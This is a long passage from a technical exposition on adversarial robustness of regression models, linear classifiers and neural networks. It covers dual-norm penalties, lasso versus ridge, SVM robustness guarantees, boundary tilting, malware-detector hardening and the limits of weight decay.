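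Scaling features individually can undo the match between penalty and attack. Analysts often divide each feature by its standard deviation before fitting ridge or the lasso. In the example with one strong feature, this turns all 10,001 features into copies of y. The lasso penalty then no longer favours the strong feature, because every way of dividing the weight has the same ℓ1 norm. Ridge gives each feature a weight of 1/10,001. But a change of 0.01 in a raw weak feature is a change of 1 in the standardised one, so the attacker can now shift the ridge prediction by almost 1, twice as far as before.

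The attacker's abilities should determine the scaling. If the attacker can change feature j by up to δⱼ, the largest shift in the prediction is Σⱼ δⱼ|βⱼ|, and this weighted sum is the matching penalty. Dividing each feature by its δⱼ and fitting an ordinary lasso has the same effect. A feature that the attacker cannot change needs no penalty for defence, though it may need one to prevent overfitting.

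### A two-feature counterexample

The Mahalanobis attack is a Euclidean version of unequal budgets. It limits √(ΔxᵀBΔx) to δ for some positive definite matrix B, and the dual norm is √(βᵀB⁻¹β). Scetbon and Dohmatob showed that early-stopped gradient descent, which is close to optimal against Euclidean attacks, can be arbitrarily worse than the best linear model against Mahalanobis attacks.

Their example has two uncorrelated features of variance 1 and no noise. The true weights are 1/√k and 1, and B is diagonal with entries 1/k and k. An attacker who uses the whole budget δ on one feature can move the first by δ√k or the second by δ/√k. When k is large, the first feature is almost useless for prediction and very easy to attack, so a good defence ignores it. But because the features have equal variances, gradient descent and ridge can only scale both true weights by the same factor.

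With δ = 1 and k = 100, the best scaled copy has an adversarial risk of 0.91, measured against the noiseless outcome. Using the second feature alone gives 0.036. At k = 10,000, the two risks are 0.90 and 0.00036.

One remedy is to replace the features x with B^(1/2)x before fitting, which turns the Mahalanobis attack into a Euclidean attack with the same δ. For k = 100, this divides the first feature by 10 and multiplies the second by 10, so their variances become 0.01 and 100. Gradient descent then learns the second weight 10,000 times as fast as the first. If it stops at t = 0.1, it has learned almost all of the second and 0.1% of the first. Scetbon and Dohmatob proved that, with this transformation, some stopping time always gives an adversarial risk within a factor of 1.6862 of the lowest possible, as in the Euclidean case. Ridge on the transformed features also works, and is equivalent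 to using the penalty λβᵀB⁻¹β on the original ones.

No linear transformation turns an ℓ∞ attack into a Euclidean one. For general norms, Scetbon and Dohmatob's guarantee contains an extra factor that measures the mismatch between the attacker's norm and the Euclidean norm. For ℓ∞ attacks on untransformed features, this factor equals d, the number of features, which makes the guarantee useless for models with thousands of features. If the features are uncorrelated, some combination of rescaling and stopping time comes within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum for any ℓp attack. But the proof constructs the rescaling from nearly optimal weights, which the analyst would not know in advance.

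### A two-stage estimator for any norm

Their second remedy avoids the search for a transformation. It uses the substitute for adversarial risk described earlier, (√R + δ‖β‖*)². The estimator has two stages:

1. Estimate the true weights β₀ and the covariance matrix Σ from the training data, with any method that suits them. If few of the true weights are non-zero, the square-root lasso is a good choice for β₀.
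2. Find the β that minimises √((β − β₀)ᵀΣ(β − β₀)) + δ‖β‖*, with the estimates in place of β₀ and Σ.

The second stage is a convex problem, and Scetbon and Dohmatob give an iterative solver that works for many norms. The resulting adversarial risk is at most 1.1124 times the optimum, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the first-stage estimates improve.

For ℓ∞ attacks on uncorrelated features, the solution to the second stage moves each weight towards zero by δt/vⱼ and sets any weight smaller than this in magnitude to zero. Here vⱼ is the variance of feature j and t is the value of √R at the solution. With unlimited data, the lasso with λ = 2δt gives the same weights. In practice t is unknown, and Scetbon and Dohmatob tune it on held-out data.

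Suppose all features have variance 1, one has a true weight of 1, and 10,000 others have true weights of 0.001. The small weights account for 1% of the outcome's variance but 10/11 of the ℓ1 norm. With δ = 0.1, the best scaled copy of the true weights has an adversarial risk of 0.97. The two-stage solution keeps 99% of the large weight and sets the small weights to zero, which reduces the risk to 0.036.

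If all the true weights had the same size, the lasso would have little advantage. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, scaling those weights by the best constant comes within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum. Matching the penalty to the attack matters when some features provide much more signal than others for the same exposure.

Scetbon and Dohmatob tested the estimator on simulated data with 200 features, ten of which had non-zero weights. Under ℓ∞ attacks, its adversarial risk fell as the training set grew. For weak attacks, most of the remaining error came from the iterative solver, which needed more steps. Against Euclidean attacks, the estimator performed about as well as the ridge-based method of Xing and colleagues.

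### When every feature is weak

All these methods need some features to be harder to exploit than others. In the opening example of weak features, each feature equals y/√d plus independent noise of variance 1/d, so all are equally easy to exploit. Subtracting δ from every feature turns an input with outcome y into one that could equally have come from an outcome of y − δ√d. Any model, linear or nonlinear, that predicts accurately on ordinary inputs must therefore be wrong by about δ√d on the altered one.

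For a linear model, the trade-off is easy to calculate. Let a be the sum of the weights divided by √d, so that the average prediction for an outcome y is ay. Accuracy requires a to be close to 1, but the ℓ1 norm is at least |a|√d however the model divides the weight. The adversarial risk is therefore at least

(1 − a)² + dδ²a²

The smallest value of this expression is dδ²/(1 + dδ²). With 10,000 features, it is 0.2 when δ = 0.005 (about a third of a feature's standard deviation) and 0.5 when δ = 0.01. For comparison, always predicting the mean gives a risk of 1, and the best model for ordinary data has a standard risk of 0.0001. No penalty or training method can produce a linear model that is both accurate and robust to attacks of this size.

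The outcome depends on the attacker's budget relative to the signal in each feature. At δ = 0.0001, the attacker can shift an accurate model's output by only 0.01, so the weak features are adequate. For larger attacks, the defender needs a feature with more signal per unit of attack, like the strong feature in the earlier example, or a way to limit what the attacker can change.

### When the dual norm is not the best penalty

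Even when a robust model exists, the dual norm is not always the best penalty for learning it from limited data. A bound by Stefansson and colleagues suggests why. Once the training budget δ exceeds a threshold that depends on the noise, the error of adversarial training on the training inputs, measured against the noiseless outcomes, is at most

6δ‖β₀‖* × (mean absolute noise) + 2δ²‖β₀‖*²

Defending against ℓ∞ attacks therefore sacrifices little accuracy if the true weights have a small ℓ1 norm. If the signal is spread evenly over 10,000 features, the ℓ1 norm is 100 times the ℓ2 norm, and the bound is correspondingly weak.

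*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank et al., 2024) compares ℓ1 and ℓ2 constraints for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks. It bounds the error of a classifier that fits the training data with the largest robust margin, assuming that the true weights classify every input correctly even under attack. The table applies these bounds to 10,000 features. In "dense" vectors every entry has size 1, and in "sparse" vectors 100 entries have size 1 and the rest are zero. The numbers are the norm-dependent part of each bound, before division by 2√n, and lower is better.

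| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 constraint | ℓ2 constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 44,500 + 10,000δ | 10,000 + 10,000δ |
| Sparse | Dense | 445 + 100δ | 1,000 + 1,000δ |
| Dense | Sparse | 44,500 + 10,000δ | 1,000 + 10,000δ |
| Sparse | Sparse | 445 + 100δ | 100 + 1,000δ |

The ℓ1 constraint has the smaller attack term when the true weights are sparse. When they are dense, the attack terms are equal because the true weights have the largest possible ℓ1 norm for their ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 constraint then has the better guarantee, especially for sparse inputs, even though the attack is ℓ∞. These guarantees are upper bounds, so they are useful for choosing which penalty to try first but not for predicting actual error rates.

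In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated the errors of an adversarially trained linear classifier on uncorrelated Gaussian features, in the limit where the numbers of examples and features are both large. They trained it with a penalty λ Σⱼ|βⱼ|^r and tuned λ separately for each r. Against ℓ∞ attacks, r = 1 did better than r = 2 when the attack was strong and there were few examples per feature. It did better because the attack changed a smaller share of inputs from correctly classified to misclassified.

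They also varied r continuously, with as many examples as features. The best r fell smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the budget grew, so at moderate budgets an intermediate penalty did better than both ridge and the lasso. For Mahalanobis attacks, the penalty based on B⁻¹ gave the lowest error under attack, and its advantage grew with the budget. The choice of norm for the penalty therefore matters most when the attack is strong and data are scarce.

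Training without a penalty still involves a choice of norm. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes, many weight vectors fit the training data, and the training algorithm determines which one it reaches. The 2021 paper *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* shows that, among classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the one with the largest margin of safety against a given attack has the smallest norm dual to the attack's. But gradient descent favours a small ℓ2 norm whatever the attack. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this remains true in adversarial training with an exponential loss and very small steps. In their simulations with Gaussian data, gradient descent and coordinate descent, which favours a small ℓ1 norm, generalised about equally well without an attack. Under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent had a larger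 gap between training and test accuracy than coordinate descent.

### Choosing a norm when the attacker is uncertain

A defence matched to one attack can leave a model highly vulnerable to another. The table uses the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. It gives the largest shift under each of three attacks for three models that all predict y perfectly.

| Weights | ℓ∞ attack, δ = 0.01 | Euclidean attack, δ = 0.5 | ℓ1 attack, δ = 1 |
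|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only (smallest ℓ1 norm) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ridge with tiny λ (smallest ℓ2 norm) | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights on all features (smallest ℓ∞ norm) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The ℓ1 attacker does best by concentrating on one feature, as a malware author might. This defeats the model that relies on the strong feature, while the ℓ∞ attacker defeats the one that relies on the weak features. Ridge is the safest of the three models if any of these attacks may occur, and no other exact fit has a worst shift much below 0.50. But ridge is a poor defence against either the ℓ1 or the ℓ∞ attacker.

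*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves a similar conflict for classifiers. In its example, an ℓ∞ attack can make all the weak features point to the wrong class, and an ℓ1 attack can do the same to the strong feature. A classifier can gain some robustness to one attack by ignoring the features that attack exploits, but the classifier cannot resist both.

Sometimes one attack includes every perturbation the other allows, which settles the choice of penalty. An ℓ∞ perturbation with budget δ_∞ has a Euclidean length of at most δ_∞√d. If the Euclidean budget δ₂ is at least δ_∞√d, the Euclidean attack includes the ℓ∞ attack, and ridge is the natural penalty. If δ₂ is no larger than δ_∞, the ℓ∞ attack includes the Euclidean attack, which favours the lasso.

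Between these limits, the defender can protect against both attacks at once. If the attacker must choose one of them, the largest shift is

max(δ_∞‖β‖₁, δ₂‖β‖₂)

This maximum is itself a norm of β, so adversarial training remains convex when the maximum replaces δ‖β‖*. If the attacker can add the two perturbations together, the largest shift is instead the sum δ_∞‖β‖₁ + δ₂‖β‖₂. A weighted average of the two gives the attacker no advantage against a linear model, because its shift is never greater than the larger of the two separate shifts.

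A simpler approach is to fit ridge, the lasso and a few penalties with r between 1 and 2, each at a range of strengths. The defender then applies the audit formula to held-out data for every plausible attack and keeps the model with the lowest worst-case error. If every candidate does badly under some attack, as in the last table, restricting the attacker may be more useful than adjusting the penalty. In that example, a secure sensor for the strong feature would make the model that uses only that feature immune to all three attacks.

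## Protecting linear classifiers

A regression model with smaller weights responds less to any perturbation. Smaller weights alone do not protect a linear classifier, because its prediction depends only on the sign of its score, xᵀβ + b, where b is the intercept. It predicts y = 1 when the score is positive and y = −1 when it is negative. Halving β and b halves every score but changes no sign, so every prediction stays the same, with or without an attack. A penalty can protect a classifier only by changing the direction of β, which rotates the boundary between the classes.

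### The worst-case margin

The margin of an example is y(xᵀβ + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation Δx changes the margin by yβᵀΔx. By the definition of the dual norm this change is never below −δ‖β‖*, and the attacks derived for regression reach that value if they push against the label. Therefore

min over ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ of y((x + Δx)ᵀβ + b) = y(xᵀβ + b) − δ‖β‖*

The attacker can overturn a correct answer once δ exceeds

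|xᵀβ + b| / ‖β‖*

which is the distance from x to the boundary, measured in the attacker's norm. Multiplying β and b by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, so the distance stays the same. For β = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input (3, 1) with label 1, the margin is 8. The boundary is 8/5 = 1.6 away for a Euclidean attacker and 8/7 ≈ 1.14 away for an ℓ∞ attacker. Dividing the weights and the intercept by 10 cuts the margin to 0.8 and leaves both distances alone.

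Shrinkage lowers the classifier's confidence. If it reduces a score from 8 to 0.8, the probability given by logistic regression falls from 99.97% to 69%. This affects a system that acts only above a fixed level of confidence, but not one that picks the more likely class.

The formula also gives the exact error rate under attack, which is the share of test examples whose margin is at most δ‖β‖*. Vilucchio and colleagues split this rate into the standard error and the boundary error, which is the share of examples that the classifier gets right without an attack but wrong under one. The norm of a classifier's weights is meaningless without the margins, although for regression it was worth reporting separately.

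### Boundary tilting

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) explained how a classifier can be accurate and still have a boundary very close to the data. Real inputs hardly vary in some directions, and a boundary can tilt along one of these without changing many of the classifier's answers. The tilt brings the boundary closer to every example.

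Suppose a linear classifier has two features, and 99 of its 100 training examples lie at (1, 0) with label 1 or at (−1, 0) with label −1. The second feature is zero for all 99, so it doesn't help to separate them. Let the boundary pass through the origin, and let θ be the angle between the weight vector β and the first axis. Every θ between −90° and 90° classifies all 99 examples correctly, but their Euclidean distance to the boundary is cos θ, which is 1 when the boundary is vertical and 0.17 when it is tilted by 80°.

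A training algorithm might produce such a tilt because of noise. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), which develops the same account, adds one noisy example to a similar two-dimensional problem. In our example, let the hundredth point lie at (−0.5, 0.1) with label 1. A boundary through the origin classifies it correctly only if tan θ exceeds 5, so the tilt must exceed about 79°.

The table shows the result of fitting a support vector machine (SVM) to these data with b = 0. An SVM minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty, here λ‖β‖₂².

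| λ | Weights | Tilt | Distance of ordinary examples to the boundary | Noisy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | (1, 15) | 86° | 0.07 | correct |
| 0.0001 | (1, 5) | 79° | 0.20 | on the boundary |
| 0.001 | (1, 0.5) | 27° | 0.89 | wrong |
| 0.01 | (1, 0.05) | 3° | 1.00 | wrong |
| 1 | (0.49, 0.0005) | 0° | 1.00 | wrong |

Increasing the penalty to λ = 0.01 makes the ordinary examples up to 15 times harder to attack but causes one training error. Increasing it further, to λ = 1, halves the useful weight with no added protection, because the boundary is already upright.

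With many features, the same geometry holds on average. If the two classes have equally many examples, the intercept cancels out of the average signed distance to the boundary, which is

½ × (distance between the class means) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between β and the line joining the two class means. The average is largest when θ = 0, which gives the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the closer mean.

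A linear classifier can have a low error rate even if its boundary is strongly tilted. Tanay and Griffin analysed Gaussian data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Increasing the boundary's tilt along the second direction from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifier's predictions. If the class means differ only in the first direction, the same change reduces the average distance to the boundary by a factor of more than six.

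### Why a penalty turns the boundary

Shrinking the weights doesn't change a classifier's answers, but a penalty on their size does affect the boundary. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* explains this through the loss, which depends on each example's margin. The margin is the signed distance to the boundary multiplied by ‖β‖₂, so the norm determines which examples contribute to the loss.

When the norm is 100, an example only 0.1 from the boundary, on the correct side, has a margin of 10 and a hinge loss of zero. Nearly all of the loss comes from misclassified examples, and training tilts the boundary to classify them correctly. When the norm is 0.01 and every example is within 10 of the boundary, no margin exceeds 1. Each example has a loss of 1 minus its margin, so minimising the average loss means maximising the average distance. Training therefore approaches the nearest-centroid boundary.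 The logistic loss behaves the same way at both extremes.

Maximising the average distance does not necessarily minimise errors under attack, because moving the boundary further from examples that were already safe raises the average without preventing any errors. The argument also concerns Euclidean distance, so it does not show that an ℓ2 penalty helps much against ℓ∞ attacks.

The essay tests the effect of λ on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. For every pair of digits, 81 SVMs were trained with penalties spread over eight powers of ten, each on 3,000 images per class. Training error was lowest for small λ, the average distance was greatest for large λ, and test error was lowest in between. A stronger penalty improves both accuracy and robustness up to that intermediate value, but beyond it improves robustness while reducing accuracy.

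Tanay and Griffin make the same distinction in theory. Some tilt can improve accuracy, because the most accurate classifier may be tilted away from the nearest-centroid boundary. Any further tilt reduces robustness without improving accuracy, and they attribute it to overfitting. Ordinary cross-validation should remove much of this excess tilt. An attacker who can exploit the useful tilt is harder to defend against, because removing that tilt reduces accuracy.

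They offer this account in place of Goodfellow and colleagues' view that many small changes add up in high dimensions. They object that the clean score also grows with the number of features. When they enlarged MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the Euclidean size of the perturbation needed to fool an SVM on 99% of test images rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side of the image, and the perturbation looked no fainter. They also built two classes of images on which a linear SVM has no adversarial examples at all. The left half of each image is noise and the right half is all black or all white, so an attacker has to repaint the right half.

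Enlarging an image, however, copies its signal into the new pixels. In the earlier example of 10,000 weak, noisy features, the signal in each feature is small compared with what an ℓ∞ attacker can add. The best weights point exactly along the line between the class means, so the boundary has no tilt. Even so, changing each feature by 0.01 moves an average member of one class to the boundary. Tilting and the accumulation of small changes both make a classifier vulnerable, but a penalty reliably reduces only the tilting.

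### Support vector machines as robust classifiers

Norm-penalised SVMs have a guarantee like the one for ridge. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an adversary who may move the training inputs by a total distance of at most c. If no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every β and b

max over Σᵢ‖Δxᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ((xᵢ + Δxᵢ)ᵀβ + b)) = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(xᵢᵀβ + b)) + c‖β‖*

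The proof bounds the left side from above and below. Moving example i lowers its margin by at most ‖Δxᵢ‖‖β‖*, so the total loss cannot rise by more than c‖β‖*. The adversary can reach that limit by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, because its loss is already positive and rises in proportion to the distance moved.

The second step of the proof requires data that no linear classifier can separate, so that every β misclassifies at least one example. If the data are separable, the right side is only an upper bound. For example, if every margin is 3, ‖β‖* = 1 and c = 1, no disturbance within the budget produces any loss, but the penalty still adds 1. Data are often separable when there are more features than examples. They are also separable for SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, a common nonlinear version that can separate any set of distinct training inputs.

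Dividing both sides by n gives the average hinge loss plus λ‖β‖* with λ = c/n, so λ is the average distance the adversary can move each example. With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.01, the adversary can move one example by 10 or all of them by 0.01. The hinge loss grows only in proportion to the distance, so concentrating the budget on one example does not allow unlimited damage, as it would with squared error.

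The usual SVM penalises the squared norm. A fit with penalty λ‖β‖₂² corresponds to one with an unsquared penalty of strength 2λ‖β‖₂, where β is the fitted coefficient vector. Because this strength depends on the fitted coefficients, the guarantee can be calculated only after fitting, as with ridge.

A test-time attacker has a separate budget for every input, so the average worst-case loss is the average of max(0, 1 − margin + δ‖β‖*). This is never more than the average hinge loss plus δ‖β‖*. Setting λ = δ in the unsquared version therefore guards against this attacker on the training data, but overstates the harm to examples with large margins. Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets as too conservative for noise, because noise rarely disturbs every example in the worst direction at once, but an attacker can.

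### A norm inside the loss or outside it

Goodfellow and colleagues described the difference between adversarial training and a penalty for logistic regression, whose loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−margin)). Under an ℓ∞ attack, adversarial training replaces each margin by its worst case and minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(δ‖β‖₁ − y(xᵀβ + b)))

An ℓ1 penalty leaves the margins alone and adds λ‖β‖₁ to the average loss.

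The norm's influence on training depends on whether it is inside the loss or added outside it. Inside the loss, a small increase in δ‖β‖₁ raises an example's loss by that increase times a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 0.88 if the worst-case margin is −2, 0.5 if it is 0 and 0.007 if it is 5. Once the model classifies an example confidently even under attack, the norm has almost no effect on that example's loss. Outside the loss, the factor is always λ, so weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even when the model classifies every example confidently under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore called ℓ1 weight decay more "worst case" than adversarial training.

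With more than two classes, a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once. The penalty treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, so it overstates the danger further.

They added that the fading is not guaranteed, and that if a model already underfits, adversarial training worsens the underfitting. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that this is what usually happens when the attacker's budget is sizeable. They tried weight decay in the experiment described at the start, in which logistic regression separates 3s from 7s and the attacker may change each pixel by a quarter of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues had not reported a run with weight decay on this model; they had tested it on a neural network.

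| Training method | Error on ordinary images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model of Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 penalty, strength 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| ℓ2 penalty, strength 0.05, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| ℓ1 penalty, strength 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | about 4% | about 29% |

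Weight decay clearly helps, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. The ℓ1 penalty, which matches the attack, does better than the ℓ2 penalty. Adversarial training does better still at about the same ordinary accuracy. A much stronger ℓ1 penalty lowered the error under attack to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues doubted that such a model would resist other attacks.

The effect of the norm did not fade in the adversarially trained model. The model began training with low confidence, and training kept shrinking the weights until only a few mattered. This fits the formula, because the trained model still misclassified about 29% of attacked test images, and the factor on the norm is above one half for each of these. The effect fades only if the boundary stays further than δ from nearly all the data, which is realistic for small budgets but was not achievable here.

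Galloway and colleagues nevertheless prefer ℓ2 weight decay, because it held up reasonably well against two kinds of attack. Setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to white reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance. The original kind of model withstood that attack but not the ℓ∞ one. Part of this difference comes from the norm rather than the training method, since a strong ℓ1 penalty produced a similar model, with a few large weights and the same vulnerability. The conflict between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks described in the previous section therefore also occurs with real images.

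They also report that adversarial training failed completely when the attack budget rose to half the pixel range, and they count this against the method. But at that budget an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could succeed.

### Attackers who change only a few features

Malware detection calls for a dense model rather than a sparse one. Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones, describes each app by a long list of binary features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses in its code, and classifies it with a linear SVM. An attacker has to disguise the app without breaking it, so each change is difficult. Because the features are binary, an ℓ1 budget is the number of features the attacker may change, and the corresponding dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

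*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) keeps the SVM's usual ℓ2 penalty and adds upper and lower limits on every weight. The limits force the model to spread its decision over many features, including redundant ones, so an attacker must change more features to alter the answer. The training problem stays convex, and the limits can differ depending on how easy each feature is to change.

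They tested this on about 121,000 harmless and 5,600 malicious apps, using the 10,000 most informative features. The attacker knew the weights and changed the most influential features first. The attacker could always add features, for instance by inserting code that never runs. In the stronger attack, the attacker could also remove features from the code, but not from the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components.

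With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless apps raised a false alarm, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, compared with fifteen for the version with limited weights. Without an attack, the version with limited weights detected slightly less malware than the best model tested, which caught over 96%.

The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the secure one. This drop alone doesn't show that the secure SVM is more robust, because dividing all the weights and the intercept by five would produce the same drop without making the classifier any harder to evade. The detection rates show that the relative sizes of the weights changed too.

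Part of the success may come from how they chose the limits. They simulated the attack on validation data and maximised the ordinary detection rate plus a small multiple of the average detection rate under attack, rather than using accuracy alone. Choosing λ by the validation error under attack follows the same principle.

A determined attacker may be able to make even fifteen changes, and no choice of weights helps against one who can make very many. Demontis and colleagues also simulated an attacker who did not know the classifier and made malware look more like harmless apps. Each change did less damage, but after enough of them malware and harmless apps had almost the same features. They conclude that the remaining weakness lies in the features, and that designers should look for features that are harder to manipulate. The attacker could not remove features from the manifest, but a detector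 restricted to those features detected markedly less malware even without an attack.

### The best penalty norm in high dimensions

A defender with many features and limited data can combine adversarial training with a penalty. Vilucchio and colleagues use their error formulas for this combination to explain why the best penalty moves from ridge towards the lasso as an ℓ∞ attack grows stronger.

For uncorrelated Gaussian features of variance 1 and noiseless labels, the error under attack depends on only two properties of the fitted weights. One is the cosine of the angle between β and the true weights, which determines the standard error:

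standard error = arccos(cosine) / π

The other quantity is δ‖β‖*/‖β‖₂, the attacker's shift relative to the typical size of a score. The attack succeeds on every correctly classified input whose score, divided by that typical size, is below this ratio. Rescaling β changes neither quantity.

The table applies these formulas to two hypothetical classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack with δ = 0.01.

| | Cosine | ‖β‖₁/‖β‖₂ | Standard error | Boundary error | Error under attack |
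|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight spread over many features | 0.95 | 50 | 10% | 29% | 39% |
| Weight on fewer features | 0.90 | 25 | 14% | 12% | 26% |

The classifier with fewer features has a less accurate direction but performs much better under attack. For a small enough δ it performs worse, because the standard error then dominates. A penalty between ridge and the lasso gives up some accuracy in direction to get a smaller ratio of norms, and a stronger attack justifies giving up more.

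The lasso's advantage when data are scarce should be interpreted cautiously. As the number of examples per feature falls towards zero, the boundary error vanishes under the lasso's ℓ1 penalty but not under the other penalties that Vilucchio and colleagues tested. However, the fitted weights are then nearly unrelated to the true ones, so the standard error approaches 50%. The attacker gains little in that extreme because the classifier is hardly better than chance.

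### Robust classifiers that fit noisy labels

Hao and Zhang showed that in regression, fitting noisy outcomes exactly can make the adversarial risk grow without limit. A classifier can avoid this because the length of its weight vector doesn't matter. Memorised noise harms it only if that noise is large relative to the useful part of the weights.

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, studied linear classifiers trained on attacked inputs by gradient descent, without any penalty. In their model, the two classes have means μ and −μ, every feature has independent noise, and a small share η of the labels may be wrong. They proved that, with far more features than examples, the classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, while its standard and adversarial error rates on new data both approach η. No classifier can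 be expected to do better when that share of the test labels is wrong.

The theorem assumes that the classes move apart as the number of features d grows, with the length of μ increasing like d^r for some r above 1/4 and at most 1/2. The distance from a class mean to the boundary is then at least of order ‖μ‖₂²/√d, which increases with d, while the budget for Euclidean attacks stays fixed. For attacks measured in norms closer to ℓ∞, the budget must also shrink as d grows.

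The theorem also limits the number of training examples, n, because it requires the number of features to exceed constant multiples of both n‖μ‖₂² and n² log n. With 10,000 features and r = 0.3, the distance to the boundary is of order 2.5, and the theorem would allow only about 40 training examples even if both constants were 1. With r = 0.4, the distance rises to about 16 and the limit falls to six examples.

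Simulations by Chen and colleagues with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels followed the predicted pattern. When ‖μ‖₂ grew like d^0.3 or d^0.4, the error under attack fell steadily towards 10% as they added features, even though the classifier fitted every training label. When it grew only like d^0.2, the error fell and then rose. Both results held under Euclidean attacks with δ = 0.1 and ℓ∞ attacks with δ = 0.01.

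Neither fitting every label nor having a small weight norm is therefore enough to show whether a classifier is robust. The results also don't justify dropping the penalty on ordinary data, which has more examples and more overlap between classes. A defender can determine how robust a particular linear classifier is by counting the held-out examples whose margin is below δ‖β‖*.

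## Using weight decay in neural networks

In a linear model, the dual norm of the weight vector determines exactly how far an attacker can move the output. In a neural network, which has many layers, the size of the weights is only loosely connected to the network's response to an attack. Weight decay is still a natural defence to try first, because most training recipes already include it.

Weight decay usually adds (λ/2)‖w‖₂² to the loss, where w is the vector of all the network's weights, as in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022). The gradient of this term is λw, so a training step with learning rate η multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ before applying the update from the original loss. For the common values η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this factor is 0.99995. Because of the ½, a weight decay of 0.0005 corresponds to λ = 0.00025 in the notation used for ridge.

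### A bound that multiplies across layers

A simple network with L layers computes

f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(… φ(W₁x)))

Each W is a matrix of weights, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Let ‖W‖ be the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. Since φ never moves two vectors further apart, a Euclidean perturbation of length δ changes the output by at most

δ × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖

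Weight decay limits this product. If the squared weights of all L layers add up to S, the product is at most (S/L)^(L/2). With one layer and one output, this limit is √S, the Euclidean length of β, and an attacker whose perturbations are bounded in that same measure of length can reach it. With more layers, the limit can be useless. Suppose each of ten layers rotates a vector of 100 numbers. Rotations preserve length, so no perturbation grows as it passes through the network. But the squared entries of a 100 × 100 rotation matrix add up to 100, so the formula allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of 100⁵, or ten billion.

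The product of the layers' true maximum stretches can also be far higher than the network's. Suppose the first of two layers multiplies two features by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer can stretch a vector tenfold, which gives a bound of 100, yet the network passes positive features through unchanged. Two layers that multiply both features by 1 compute the same function, and their squared weights add up to 4 instead of about 200. Weight decay favours the second version, but this doesn't make the network any more robust, because every attack works as well as before.

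Networks with a single hidden layer have a better guarantee. Such a network computes Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ) plus a constant, where hidden unit i has incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ. Its output cannot change faster than Σᵢ|aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖₂ per unit of Euclidean distance, and this sum is at most half the sum of the squared weights. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) use this property in the proofs in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. This bound can also be loose. If 100 hidden units have perpendicular incoming weights and each contributes 0.1 to the sum, the bound is 10, but the true rate of change is never above 1.

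Weight decay has the same limitation in neural network classifiers as in linear ones. Galloway and colleagues (2018) point out that in an L-layer network without biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every class's score by c^L. Halving the weights of a four-layer network divides the scores by 16, and the class with the highest score stays the same. Shrinkage can therefore help only by changing how much each example contributes to the loss during training.

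### Networks with normalisation layers

Many modern networks contain batch normalisation, which weakens the link further. For each hidden unit, a batch normalisation layer takes the unit's input h, subtracts the mean μ over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation s. If weight decay multiplies the incoming weights by c, it multiplies h, μ and s by c too:

(ch − cμ)/(cs) = (h − μ)/s

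When a normalisation layer follows a layer's weights, halving those weights cuts their ridge penalty by three quarters but leaves the network's output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Weight decay still changes how such a network learns. Because the function is the same at w and at w/2, the gradient at w/2 is twice as large. At the same learning rate, the relative change in the weights is then four times as large. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe this increase in the effective learning rate as a known effect. They add that weight decay keeps some of its usual influence on the loss, because designers rarely normalise every layer.

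A small weight norm is poor evidence that a network is robust. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that adversarial training, which is meant to make networks robust, produces larger weight norms than training on ordinary data. The paper's tentative explanation is that networks with small weights cannot fit the attacked training examples.

### The first tests of weight decay

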